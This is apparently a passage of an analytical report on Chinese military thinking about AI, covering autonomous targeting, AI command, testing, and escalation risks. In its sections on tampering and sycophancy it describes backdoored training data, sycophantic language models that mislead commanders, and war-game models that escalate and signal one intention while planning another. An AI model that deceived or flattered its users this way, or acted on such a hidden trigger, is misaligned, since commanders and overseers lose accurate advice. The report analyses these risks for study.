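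Gao and Chen, from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a version of it in *PLA Daily* in 2025. In their model, which Wang and colleagues translate, nobody assigns a weapon to a target beforehand. Target lists go out in real time, and a decision-support system compares the available weapons, distributes the tasks and closes the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to destroying it) on its own. Gao and Chen borrow the terms "orders" and "dispatching orders" from delivery and ride-hailing apps. A person can still decide what goes on the list, as a customer decides what to order, but does not choose the weapon or how it reaches the target.

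The commander loses the chance to judge each case. Suppose that at six in the morning he writes a rule approving attacks on all mobile radars in a valley, and at nine a column of refugees stops beside one of them. An officer who had to approve that attack might have seen the refugees and refused. The commander had no reason to mention refugees when he wrote the rule. He can still cancel it, but first he has to learn that something is wrong, and most of what he knows about the valley now comes from the swarm.

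Each approval also covers far more cases. If 20 rules cover the 12,000 proposals made each hour, each rule applies to an average of 600 cases an hour, and a badly worded rule causes repeated errors until somebody notices. Designers can have the software refer doubtful cases to the supervisor. If it refers 1 percent, he gets 120 an hour, which he can manage. But the software then determines which cases count as doubtful, so he never sees those it got wrong but rated as certain.

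### The debate about a "battle brain"

PLA authors also want AI to help run whole operations. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) describes this as a move from weapons towards a "battle brain", a system for command and control on the battlefield. PLA researchers see it as the next development, though a distant one. They expect better simulations to train officers who have never fought and to supply data for the future system. The obstacles they see include bias, unreliable software, political risk and a shortage of trustworthy data.

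The PLA's interest in using AI for command goes back to AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Kania reports that the PLA held high-level seminars on the match. The Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission called for the army to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in planning and command. PLA analysts had also studied Deep Green, an American research project of the 2000s meant to predict how a battle would develop and offer the commander options. One Chinese commentary compared the Go board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison leaves out a good deal, since commanders, unlike Go players, cannot see the whole battlefield and may face jamming.

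Authors who want machines to do more usually write about speed. In 2024 Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote in *PLA Daily* of intelligent combat systems that "can see, understand, learn, and think" and make "instant kills" possible (translation by Wang and colleagues). Pei, Shi and Huo of NUDT expected groups of unmanned systems to become the "main actors" in warfare as their autonomy improves. Gao and Chen also describe a kill chain that closes itself, although they still call the software that closes it "decision support". Li Minghai goes furthest, forecasting networks that make strategic decisions without people.

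An article in *PLA Daily* on 31 December 2024 took the opposite view. It argued that AI lacks self-awareness, cannot reflect on its actions and cannot take responsibility for them, while a human commander can improvise and exploit an enemy's weakness. Its formula was "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a story from the South China Morning Post. Under this formula, machines may analyse data and suggest actions, but commanders make the final decisions, partly to guard against software whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

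The view that humans should stay in command is by far the more common one in the army's newspaper. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. One author wrote in 2025 that AI cannot settle who holds authority and responsibility in command, because only a human commander can bear the risk of war.

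Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the share that insists on the commander's authority grew only slightly. Lim counted keywords and did not interpret each article. Because *PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, his figures reflect what the institution is willing to print rather than what its officers believe. They do show that the PLA has kept stressing the commander's authority as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

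The two camps differ less than their slogans suggest. "Humans plan and AI executes" leaves open how much counts as execution. It could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person approves an operation in the morning and machines choose all the targets until evening. Yuan Yun, for example, divides decisions into three levels, keeping strategy for people but putting target selection at the level where AI plays the central part. An author can therefore defend the commander's final authority and still accept weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

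Some of the disagreement is about timing. NDU Press (2025), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes PLA authors who think AI cannot fully replace people yet but expect machine decision-making to develop in phases. In the first phase, a commander might use a language model trained on ancient battles to find which one resembles his own situation. He still makes the decision, provided the model's answers are not just what he wants to hear. *PLA Daily* has warned of this danger, according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

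American officers give much the same assurance. *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (Goodrich, 2026) reports that a speaker at an army symposium in Honolulu in May 2026 said AI "is not designed to replace the commander" and would help him make more timely decisions. It becomes harder to both keep the commander and speed up his decisions when a swarm sends him 12,000 proposals an hour.

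The limits of current AI may keep people involved for a while, whatever the theorists want. Wang and colleagues judge that existing AI is good at finding and classifying targets but lacks the robust "world model", an understanding of physics, causes and social consequences, that difficult tactical decisions require. They based this on the systems of late 2025, so it may not hold for long. They also accept that AI can already handle many attacks in which the target is clear, and an overloaded commander would hand over those decisions first.

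### The Party's reasons for and against

Apart from international law, China's leaders want to keep control of weapons to preserve the Party's "absolute command" of the army. Kania infers that this could make them as reluctant to delegate to machines as to officers. In 2017 she also thought the PLA might find AI harder to use if anyone saw it as a challenge to the Party's authority. As an example, she mentions two chatbots, one of them from Microsoft, which the Chinese company Tencent shut down after they criticised the Party as "corrupt and incompetent". The Party would be much more worried by an AI in a command post that ignored its orders.

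The same distrust can also be a reason to use machines. PLA commanders already use modern communications to bypass the officers between them and a unit, a habit called "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Kania thought this might show that they distrust their subordinates, and suggested that AI could appeal to the PLA as a way around its personnel problems. Senior leaders may see software that carries out their plan exactly as more obedient than an officer with his own opinions.

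Xi's purges have made this idea more topical. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, that left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin on the commission, and Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

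Several analysts have inferred that AI could help make up for disloyal or inexperienced officers. Nouwens suggests that leaders might seek AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty if corruption at the top continues. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that the leadership may use decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim goes furthest, treating the purges and the turn to AI as parts of one attempt by Xi to control an army he does not trust.

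The procurement requests show that the PLA is buying decision aids, but the analysts are inferring the motive. Any modern army might buy such systems because they are useful. Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with AI, but this is weak evidence against the theory because the newspaper could hardly print that the Party's leader distrusts his generals.

If Xi does hope to replace unreliable officers with reliable machines, he will still need people to write the software, update it and notice when it fails. Kania expects automated systems to need better-trained personnel in many cases. Wang and colleagues found PLA writers complaining that military decision-makers know too little about AI. An officer who does not understand a system is poorly placed to overrule it, and he may also be unwilling to try if he has watched his superiors disappear.

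Lim adds that a command system needs readiness reports, supply figures and exercise results, all of which officers write. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in new disciplinary rules. If frightened officers exaggerate, the battle brain will plan with units that are not ready to fight. A targeting system that works from its own cameras and radar has much less of this problem. The purges may therefore do more harm to the plan for an AI commander than to the development of autonomous weapons.

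## Unreliable models and unintended killing

A targeting system that works from its own cameras and radar can attack the wrong thing, even though it does not depend on reports from frightened officers. Its commander may have a good radio link, plenty of time and a lawful target in mind, but the weapon will still act against his intent if its software misinterprets the sensor data and he does not notice the error.

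Modern target recognition usually relies on a neural network, a program that engineers train rather than write rule by rule. They give it thousands of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. It can then classify new images, as long as they resemble the training images. Smoke, snow or a camouflage net may change a target's appearance enough for the network to misclassify it.

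Even a low error rate does a lot of harm when few of the objects in view are targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone searches a district with 10 armoured vehicles and 990 civilian ones. Its software recognises 95 percent of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of the civilian ones for armour. On average it identifies 9.5 armoured vehicles and 9.9 civilian ones as armoured, so more than half of the vehicles it identifies as targets are civilian. If smoke raises the error rate for civilian vehicles to 5 percent, the civilian share rises to 84 percent. The same software would be right about 99 percent of the vehicles it identified as armoured on a test range with clear air and equal numbers of both kinds.

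### Two surveys of Chinese doubts

Chinese specialists have written about these weaknesses in some detail. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 were by writers with different or unknown affiliations.

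Most of the experts who discuss AI's shortcomings doubt that anyone can use it responsibly and effectively in its current state. They fear that it will kill civilians or friendly troops, and that losing control of it could start or widen a war. They also expect soldiers to avoid weapons they don't trust. Even so, they generally want China to develop AI weapons, because they see them as the country's best chance of catching up with the United States.

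Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are among Chinese experts. He searched for articles that combine AI with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which favours authors who think about escalation. That may be why he found so much concern about escalation while the CNA study of newspaper articles found almost none. He counted recommendations as admissions of weakness because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. This is reasonable, though an engineer may ask for better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad. One reason to trust the articles is that their authors were writing for other Chinese specialists and had little reason to mislead foreigners.

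An American military journal published a survey of about 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* printed in 2023. PLA theorists expected AI to transform battlefield awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and operations to influence what people think. The risks they listed included unreliable or biased data, malfunctions, enemy manipulation, loss of human control and unintended escalation. The analyst concluded that the PLA knows it may be overestimating AI but remains very ambitious.

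By 2023, the army's newspaper was also printing worries about escalation, but this survey and the CNA study used samples too different to prove that concern has grown. The opinions in both surveys predate the PLA's wide use of language models, and the newer Chinese texts describe problems that neither survey covers.

### Training for a war that nobody has fought

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and several writers in Bresnick's survey worry that it has no combat data for training intelligent weapons. Data from exercises is a poor substitute because exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Specialists at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the navy still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it, which introduces errors and keeps other units from using it.

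Civilian companies can train image recognition on billions of photographs from the internet. But military systems need pictures of secret equipment and recordings of signals from particular radars and weapons, which are not available online, as Bresnick points out in *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*, a 2026 report by the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

A war would supply data, but some Chinese authors doubt that anyone could label it reliably. If a missile destroys what looked like a launcher, the attacker may never learn whether it was a dummy. If engineers label a dummy as a launcher, they will train the next version of the software to attack dummies. False reports from China's own officers cause a similar problem. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarising Lim's essay, reports that the Chinese military press often discusses distorted and falsified data but rarely connects it with the purges.

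The proposed solutions include techniques for learning from few examples. Engineers can enlarge a small collection by altering its images, adapt a network trained on a similar problem, or add human knowledge in a form that software can use. They can also hire commercial firms to process the data. A network trained on rotated and darkened photographs of a tank learns to recognise that tank at dusk, but it learns nothing about a tank missing from the photographs or how a frightened driver behaves at a roadblock. Commercial firms can clean up military data, but they, like the military, have no records of a war over Taiwan.

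### Deception and tampering

An enemy can also deliberately make the software fail by using an "adversarial sample", an input designed to cause an error. For example, a barely noticeable pattern painted on a vehicle can make a neural network classify it as something else. Several authors in the CSET survey warn that neural networks are vulnerable to this, especially when trained on too little data. Others worry about older tricks such as camouflage and false targets, or about the difficulty of telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters.

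These tricks can kill people as well as waste ammunition. If a defender gives a barge the radar signature of a warship and moors it near a ferry terminal, a weapon that the PLA ordered to attack a warship may attack the barge and hit the ferries, even if it works exactly as designed.

Tampering with the training data is harder to detect. An intruder could add images that teach the network to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark, and the network would then pass every test that does not include the mark. Chinese authors recommend better intrusion detection and blockchain records that make changes to data visible. But they point out that an army can never be sure whether an enemy is already inside its networks, so it cannot be sure of its AI either. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* treats such weaknesses as the same kind of risk as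 existing cyber risks, but with worse consequences once forces depend on AI to see and decide.

A related weakness of language models is that training one on a small set of dangerous examples can make it give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* describes a study in *Nature* that found this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen-2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese state media covered the study but gave the impression that it had tested only Western models, so Chinese readers may not have heard the full findings.

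This matters to the PLA because it adapts existing models by training them further. In *Artificial Eyes* (2025), Recorded Future judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work. None of these sources shows that such training has damaged a Chinese military system, but an officer who read only the state media would have less reason to check for such damage.

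### Approving what nobody can explain

Many of these errors would do less harm if the operator could see why the software reached its conclusion. The operator usually sees only a result, such as "armoured vehicle, 94 percent", computed from millions of internal numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason a person could examine. If most of the tanks in the training photographs stood on muddy tracks, the network may have learned to associate mud with tanks, and a bus on a muddy track may also score 94 percent. Chinese authors in the CSET survey call this lack of explanation one of the main bottlenecks in AI, and some consider it a particular danger in nuclear command and early warning.

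In an August 2025 article, researchers in the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission wrote of a "trust crisis" caused by the opacity of AI decisions, according to Colville. They also asked whether the operator, the developer or the state should be responsible if a system causes civilian deaths or war crimes. Colville cautions that the PLA may have allowed the article to appear as a signal or to mislead, but the concerns in it match those of the journal authors.

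The usual answer in *PLA Daily* is that the commander bears ultimate responsibility, and one contributor repeated it in 2026. This assigns blame but does not help the commander judge a 94 percent score. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, made a similar argument against the United States in March 2026, saying that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes responsibility in war.

Software can also misread an order. The News International's *AI warfare* describes this as an "intention gap", in which the system interprets an instruction instead of simply carrying it out, and a person may approve the action without understanding that interpretation. For example, a commander might order a system to keep a convoy from reaching a bridge, with a roadblock in mind. The system might propose hitting the first lorry as it passes through a village, since this would also stop the convoy.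 If the screen shows only the lorry and the expected delay, the commander may approve the strike without knowing about the village.

Precise displays make such mistakes harder to notice. A screen can show a bus's position to the nearest metre and still label it a tank. In June 2026 Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao wrote in *PLA Daily* that pursuing "precise command" mechanically could lead to misjudgements and rigid tactics, and that a flood of information may create a new kind of fog. Another contributor argued the same year that AI has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of command rather than removing it.

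Soldiers may react by trusting the software too little. On 18 May 2026 *PLA Daily* complained that some units lack confidence in their new systems and coordinate poorly with them, according to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*. Some units have not studied how the equipment works, the complaint added, and others store it away like treasure. *PLA Daily* did not name the units or say how many there were.

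### When software agrees with the commander

On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* published an article about AI "sycophancy", the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear even when the facts contradict it. Liu reports that the contributor called this a "severe threat" to an army that relies increasingly on automated systems, and considered it far more dangerous in war than in daily life. The article traces the problem to how developers train the models and to user feedback. People tend to give better ratings to answers they agree with, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree with users.

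A sycophantic model can confirm a plan by distorting its assessment and omitting alternatives. The *PLA Daily* contributor feared that officers would end up in "information cocoons", in which everything they read supports what they already believe. This could lead to miscalculation, greater losses and collateral damage.

An invented example shows how this can make human approval an ineffective check. A commander believes that each of 100 convoys is carrying missiles, but 30 are carrying food. Software that judges the evidence regardless of his opinion disputes 24 of the 30, and he cancels those attacks, so six food convoys are hit. If the wording of his questions sways the software toward his opinion, the software may dispute only 5, and 25 food convoys are hit. The commander personally approves every attack in both cases, so an inspector reading the approval records would see nothing wrong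 with the procedure.

More time does not solve this problem, though it might for a supervisor with too many targets to review. The commander could question the software for an hour and become more certain with every answer.

The danger is no longer entirely theoretical for the PLA. Chieh Chung, a Taiwanese defence researcher quoted by UDN, says the PLA began testing command tools based on language models at battalion level in early 2026. He adds that it hopes the tools will eventually serve front-line commanders as an "AI chief of staff". A tool that always agreed with the commander would be of little use in that role.

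According to Sputnik's Arabic service, a Russian state outlet that relayed the South China Morning Post's report, the article recommends that software used in sensitive tasks show its assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, other scenarios and the level of risk. It also recommends that officers review the results, compare different models and learn to question what they read.

Comparing models works well only if they make different mistakes. If three models each independently overlook a false target 20 percent of the time, all three overlook it in only 0.8 percent of cases. But models that were trained on similar ratings and receive the same leading question may all make the same mistake. A second model would help more if it never saw the commander's opinion. Requiring evidence against the conclusion is also useful, although a sycophantic model could comply by raising only weak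 objections.

Western writers have reached similar conclusions. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* presents work by Jonathan Kwik, who recommends better design and better training for soldiers. The Dutch army, for example, is developing its own language model, DefGPT. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) treats the damage that language models do to human judgement as a deeper danger than lethal autonomy, as the Pentagon rushes to deploy these models.

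### The warning about humanoid robots

In July 2025, Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang warned in *PLA Daily* that large-scale use of humanoid robots in war could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", followed by legal charges and moral condemnation. Dang notes in *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters* that the newspaper did not give the writers' affiliations.

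The authors concluded that military humanoids "clearly violate" the first of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Every other weapon that attacks people by itself also violates this law, whatever its shape. A robot built to obey it would be useless for combat.

A workable rule would have to be narrower, for example that the robot must never attack civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. To follow it, the robot must recognise all of these people, including a wounded man who is still holding his rifle. This is more pressing for a human-shaped robot because it can climb stairs and open doors, so it will meet people at close range inside their homes. Yuan and his colleagues called for "ethical and legal research" to avoid moral pitfalls, but did not conclude that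 the PLA should give up such robots.

*PLA Daily* has also praised humanoids. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into 'intelligent warfare'* summarises a commentary that credits them with tactical flexibility and a role in strategic deterrence. In 2026, the newspaper called for moving the technology to training grounds faster, Baptista reported for Reuters. There is still time for the research, because Reuters found no armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit, and Humanoid.guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots* describes current models as unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

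### Testing, legal review and limits on force

Chinese engineers discuss testing more concretely than any other remedy, and they openly acknowledge how little of it they can do. Authors in the CSET survey write that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may meet. If ten conditions matter, such as light, weather and terrain, and each has only five settings, there are almost 10 million combinations. Testing each combination once, at one test a minute, would take nearly 19 years.

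Engineers can test a weapon on a sample of cases, but finding rare errors takes a large sample. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its proposed targets are wrong, they need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. A swarm that met this standard and proposed 1,200 targets an hour could still get about one wrong every hour. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the war, and an army without combat data cannot know whether they do. Engineers may have to repeat the trials after a major software update.

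The paper adds that tests are expensive and can themselves be dangerous. China lacks common standards for testing intelligent weapons, and specialists do not know how to measure a weapon's intelligence. The paper recommends standard sets of test data, better simulations and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. It also recommends that developers test each component before connecting it to the others. A drone that performs well alone may fail in a swarm, where it acts on data from other drones.

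Better explanations would help an officer catch some of the errors that testing misses. If the software marked the part of the image that determined its answer, he could see that it had reacted to mud rather than the vehicle. But a supervisor with 20 seconds for each target has very little time to look. A convincing but false explanation could also make him trust a wrong answer more.

Legal review also depends on testing. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds China, requires states to examine whether a new weapon would break international law. Lawyers can judge a rifle from its known effects, but for a neural network they need to know how often it mistakes a civilian for a soldier, and in what conditions. They cannot work this out during the review if the engineers do not know.

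Limits on force are more dependable when they do not rely on the network being right. A rule against shooting the wounded fails whenever the robot does not recognise a wounded person, but a lock that allows only three shots before an operator renews permission works however the robot classifies its target. The lock limits how many people one error can kill, though it cannot prevent the first mistake and makes the robot less useful in a long fight.

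Bresnick found that the American and Chinese militaries both struggle to make AI trustworthy and to use their data well, though he did not compare the two countries systematically. He considers the shortage of military data and the weak standards and testing more specific to the PLA. The Pentagon does have a published rule, Directive 3000.09, that requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons.

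That rule has not made American software reliable, as failures of target recognition in the Replicator exercises showed. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, a generative AI system for military use, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning, which staff officers need to work out distances and routes. They say procurement problems make such faults harder to fix.

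## How automated responses could turn a crisis into a war

Even with better testing, two reliable systems can still escalate a crisis into a war by reacting to each other. The PLA has long been confident that its commanders can prevent this.

### The PLA's confidence in steering a crisis

"War situation control" is the PLA's term for steering how a crisis or war develops and keeping it within chosen limits. A commander with this skill can treat a crisis as an opportunity, raising the pressure by a measured amount to win a concession and then lowering it again. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) cites official PLA guidance from 2013 that describes measured escalation as useful for reaching political goals. Chinese strategists have become more cautious in recent years, but they still appear optimistic that planning and technology will let them control a conventional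 war. They are less sure that they could control a nuclear one.

Suppose a Chinese frigate cuts across the path of an American destroyer to make it leave an area. The manoeuvre works only if the American captain recognises it as a threat rather than the start of an attack, and has time to think before reacting. The Chinese captain must also be able to turn away at the last moment. If software on either ship reacts within a second, nobody has time to send or understand such a warning.

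Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, mostly by authors in the PLA or the defence industry. Almost all of those that discuss escalation argue that AI will make it harder to control. Specialists at NUDT write that large-scale military use of AI will "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Authors from the PLA Air Force expect AI to "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises.

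The great majority of writers worry about the pace of AI-enabled operations and about handing decisions to machines. If events move faster, officials have less time to find out what happened, and if a machine makes a decision, there may be nobody to ask about it. Others worry that the software is opaque. An officer who cannot predict what his own side's software will do is even less likely to predict what the enemy's will do. Some fear that competition will lead countries to field systems before testing them properly, and that a malfunction will then set off a conflict.

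Other articles discuss autonomous weapons that escape their operators' control and provoke the other side. One warns of "infinite escalation". The articles also predict that AI will make cyber operations more dangerous, because software that attacks and defends networks could escalate a cyber conflict into a wider one.

These articles are not PLA policy, and Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its guidance on crises. His collection probably overlaps with the 59 articles behind his CSET study, so the two reviews should not count as independent evidence. No war has yet pitted two largely automated forces against each other, so the articles could not draw on a real case. Some of their reasoning comes from abroad. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes two PLA analysts who follow an article by the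 Western scholar James Johnson.

### A chain of automated replies

Jiang Tianjiao, who studies emerging technologies and security at Fudan University, warned in September 2026 that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country could mistake that response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026).

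In a hypothetical case, software guarding the network that connects China's coastal radars detects a flood of strange traffic from a server at an American base, where a maintenance program has malfunctioned. The software blocks the traffic and disables the server. That server also relayed position reports from American drones on patrol, so an American defensive system registers an attack on a military network during a patrol and jams the nearest Chinese radars. Chinese air defence software treats the sudden loss of radar coverage as a sign of an approaching raid and fires at the drones.

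Every system except the maintenance program has worked as intended. Each side's software detects what the other side has done but not why. The Americans know that somebody disabled their server but can't know about the strange traffic. The Chinese know that their radars have gone blind but may not know that their own software disabled a server a minute earlier. An official might work it out by telephoning a colleague at the network centre, but that would take more than a minute.

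Missiles can be fired early in a chain of automated responses, because some weapons already fire without waiting for a person. CNAS (2022) pointed out that weapons on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. At the time, both countries still required a human decision in nuclear command, but not for the defensive systems on warships that might meet at sea.

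Automation could make a crisis escalate faster than diplomats can respond. Suppose each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the action it answers. After ten replies, the latest action is about 6.2 times as strong as the first (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Those ten replies take ten days if each side needs a day to respond, which gives ambassadors time to meet, but only five minutes if software replies every 30 seconds.

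*r* can exceed 1 even if neither side is aggressive. If both intend to answer in kind, but each assumes the worst and overestimates the other's action by 20 percent, each reply will be 20 percent stronger than the action before it. If each reply is instead only 0.8 times as strong as the last action, the tenth reply will be about a tenth as strong as the original action. Designers could program their systems to reply this mildly, but an enemy who found out could attack and expect only weak retaliation.

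People can bring the exchange under control if they get the chance. Suppose officers make every fifth reply, at 0.4 times the strength of the last action, and software makes the rest at 1.2 times. After ten replies, the strength is about 0.7 times its starting level (1.2⁸ × 0.4²). At one reply a day, the officers have to understand the situation and step in twice in ten days, but at one reply every 30 seconds, they have to do so twice in five minutes.

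Real escalation moves between different kinds of action, such as disabling a server and shooting down an aircraft, rather than growing smoothly along one scale. Software can take only the actions its designers have connected it to, so a program that can only block network traffic will still be blocking traffic after a hundred replies. Limiting a program's authority this way stops automated escalation more reliably than an attentive officer does, though the other side's leaders could still answer a blocked network with a missile.

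People also start wars through fear, pride and bad information, so a machine is not always worse than the person it replaces. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume that grew out of a workshop in Beijing, reports that East Asian experts see advantages in machines that decide by objective criteria and avoid human error. An automated defence that recognises a harmless maintenance fault could prevent a crisis that a nervous officer would have started. But a crisis tends to produce faults that the system's designers never thought of, and the system would have to recognise those too.

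### Two meanings of "flash war"

Paul Scharre popularised the term "flash war" for an accidental conflict between automated systems. He took the idea from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading at the Chicago exchange helped end the fall, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

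Scharre argues that no outside authority can halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading. Traders can also study the market in which their programs meet, while armies keep their software secret from each other, so neither side can test beforehand how the two systems will interact.

The comparison with automated trading suits some kinds of combat better than others. Trading programs deal with each other thousands of times a second, while a ship takes hours to change position and a missile takes minutes to arrive. These delays give people some time to intervene even when the software decides instantly. Cyber attacks and jamming come closest to the speed of trading, which fits Jiang's emphasis on networks.

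Chinese writers have also used the term "flash war", but in a different sense. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), a discussion paper by the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association for the Stanley Center in the United States, predicts that hypersonic weapons and large swarms will bring an "era of flash wars". It says that autonomous fighting between intelligent systems "might be the only way out" of such a war, and that people already have no choice but to rely on these systems in cyberspace and electronic warfare. It cites Chen Hanghui, the PLA writer usually credited with the concept of a battlefield singularity, and a European essay on flash wars.

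Scharre sees a flash war as an accident that governments should prevent, while the Chinese paper describes it as a kind of war that armies will have to fight. An army that takes the paper's view will build systems that respond instantly, and those systems are the most likely to cause the accident Scharre wants to prevent. The association also sees risks. It asks how anyone can tell whether an attack is imminent, which is what the software in the radar example gets wrong, and it considers an agreement to control military algorithms unlikely while relations between the great powers are so poor.

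### Language models in simulated crises

The automated defences in these examples follow fairly narrow rules. Language models can also escalate a crisis by advising the people who still make the decisions. The PLA has begun testing command tools based on such models. The Decoder reports that the Georgetown researchers who studied the PLA's procurement requests see a risk of escalation in using AI to make up for inexperienced officers. Such officers have less experience to help them recognise bad advice.

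Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They put one language model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, some with an invasion and some with a cyber attack. The researchers scored each action by its severity.

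All five models in the study escalated, often suddenly and without an obvious cause. The models tended to build up their forces in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

The experiment now has mainly historical value because its models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. The countries were fictional, and the models had to choose from a fixed list of actions. No human players faced the same situations, so the results do not show whether people would have been more careful.

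The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models hundreds of scenarios involving named countries and asked what each country should do. Alibaba's Qwen2 was among the models that recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An army's choice of model could therefore affect the advice it gets, and armies from different countries could get different advice from the same model.

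In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) cites his finding that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the crises. This figure counts every game in which at least one side used a nuclear weapon. The strikes were usually limited to the battlefield, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

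Payne's models reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs, sometimes signalled one intention while planning another, and never surrendered. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline but escalated much more readily when it faced one, which matters for a debate about time pressure. The sample was only 21 games, all of which began as nuclear crises, and no lives were at stake. The study is better evidence of the risk of relying on such a model for advice than of what an army would do, because an officer can reject the advice.

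### How a crisis could become nuclear

Su and Yuan translate a Chinese text that lists three ways of combining AI with nuclear weapons. AI can analyse intelligence and advise decision-makers, improve command and control, or make missile launchers more autonomous. Jiang writes that AI can speed up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders, and make them more resilient. But Chinese authors also describe several ways AI could lead to nuclear use.

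The most obvious way this could happen is an accident in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some of the writers Bresnick reviews fear that AI which behaves unexpectedly could make these systems less reliable and cause an accidental nuclear conflict. The standard precedent dates from 1983, when Soviet satellites falsely reported American missiles after their sensors picked up sunlight reflected from clouds, as Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation, but we can't know whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion.

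Petrov had a reason for his doubt that did not depend on the satellites. An officer could not get such a reason from a second AI system that had received the same false data. Jiang adds that an enemy could plant false data, and that disinformation and a flood of reports could keep leaders from telling what is true in the few minutes they have.

AI could also endanger the missiles a country needs for retaliation, even if every system works perfectly. A government that expects enough of its missiles to survive a first strike can wait before launching them. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports that Chinese analysts fear AI will help an enemy find and track nuclear weapons, which would weaken the ability to retaliate and shorten the time for decisions. They worry in particular about American surveillance of China's land-based and sea-based launchers, and about missile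 defences that AI makes more accurate.

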